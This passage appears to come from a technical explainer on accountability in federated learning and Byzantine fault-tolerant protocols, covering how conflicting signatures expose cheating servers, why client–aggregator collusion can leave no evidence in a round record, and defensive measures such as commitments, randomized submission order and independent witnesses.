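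Larger groups of servers can preserve evidence even when too many of them cheat. Suppose ten servers vote on the next model, and clients accept a model once seven servers have signed it. If two different models each have seven signatures from the same vote, at least four servers must have signed both, because there are 14 signatures and only ten servers. The rules forbid signing both models, so the signatures prove that those servers cheated.

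The evidence identifies every cheating server only if few cheated. If exactly four cheated, it identifies all of them, but if six did, two may have signed only one model and avoided identification.

Byzantine fault-tolerant (BFT) protocols let servers reach agreement even if some of them misbehave. With 3t + 1 servers, these protocols normally tolerate up to t cheaters; in the example, t is 3. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that when up to 2t servers cheat and honest servers accept contradictory results, some protocols still let an investigator identify at least t + 1 culprits.

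When the contradictory results come from successive votes, an investigator also has to show that servers had no valid reason to change their votes. How many servers' records this takes can depend on small differences in what the servers store. In one version of HotStuff, a widely used agreement protocol, one honest server's record is enough to identify t + 1 culprits. Another version requires records from t + 1 honest servers, so the investigator may be unable to prove the case if some of them have deleted their logs.

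Other protocols tolerate t cheaters with only 2t + 1 servers by relying on messages arriving on time. Sheng and colleagues proved that these protocols cannot provide such evidence once too many servers cheat, even if an investigator has every server's records. DIST-FL also uses a bare majority, but it relies on protected hardware as well, so the result does not automatically apply to it.

All this evidence depends on signatures that contradict each other. If seven of the ten servers sign the same false model and no other, their signatures agree. Someone then has to recompute the model from the clients' signed updates to show that the signed model is false, and the seven signatures become evidence against those servers.

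### Why some collusion leaves no evidence in the record

Histories A and C of the four-client example leave the same record, although the aggregator is guilty only in C. The same problem arises in any protocol if four premises hold:

1. The judge decides only from the round record and has no other evidence.
2. The malicious client could have chosen the same update without help.
3. The aggregator does everything in the record that the protocol requires.
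4. The private messages leave no trace in the record.

Let q be the probability that the judge blames the aggregator after reading such a record. If the client acted alone, the judge wrongly blames an honest aggregator with probability q. If they colluded, the judge fails to blame a guilty one with probability 1 − q. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so a judge that never blames an honest aggregator will never catch a colluding one. Stronger signatures or proofs about the same record won't change that.

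The argument does not cover collusion in which the aggregator skips the length check. Opening the commitments reveals what the aggregator ignored, which violates the third premise. The other premises also suggest ways to make collusion easier to detect.

A client that acts alone usually has to guess the other clients' updates. If its guesses were good enough to hit a chosen result exactly in 30 per cent of rounds, it would do so ten times in a row only about once in 170,000 tries, while a client that succeeds every time with the aggregator's help would always do so. Such a run is strong evidence that the client knew the other updates, although it might have intercepted them or received them from a source other than the aggregator. Careful colluders can avoid the pattern by missing their target on purpose.

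A colluding client that needs the honest updates must wait for them, so it will tend to submit last, but so will an honest hospital with a slow connection. To tell them apart, the consortium could draw lots each round to decide which clients submit early and which late. If client 4's updates are harmful only when it submits late, a slow connection is not a good explanation for the pattern. The submission times must come from a public board or an independent witness, because a colluding aggregator can put a false time on a receipt.

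If every client commits to its update before anyone delivers one, a client that receives a leaked update can't use it to change its own in that round. Guo's protocol has a similar effect when updates are masked and summed. Clients commit to the secrets behind their masks before the aggregator publishes the masked total, so colluders must fix the sum of their own updates before they learn the result.

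The aggregator can still pass on information from earlier rounds. Under plain averaging this adds little, because a client can already work out the previous total from the published model. It helps more under a rule such as Krum, which compares individual updates, because the client can design its next update to resemble those the rule selected.

If an independent witness, such as an enclave or a second server, receives the updates, the aggregator may never see them, in which case it can't leak them. This requires trusting the witness instead, and works only if the witness isn't colluding too. An enclave's host can also learn the updates by rolling the enclave back and rerunning it, unless a ledger prevents repeated runs.

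Evidence from outside the record, such as a confession or seized messages, can separate the two cases, but it also has to be checked. Client 4 might confess and falsely accuse the aggregator to share the blame, or forge a chat log. A message with the aggregator's signature would be much harder to dispute.

Client 4 might also have the secret random number that opens hospital 2's commitment. Hospital 2 sent that number only to the aggregator, so if nobody broke into either computer, one of the two must have leaked it. Hospital 2 therefore remains under suspicion even if it is honest. If client 4 can open the commitments of all nine other hospitals, a leak from the aggregator's side is by far the simplest explanation, because the aggregator is the only party they all sent their numbers to.
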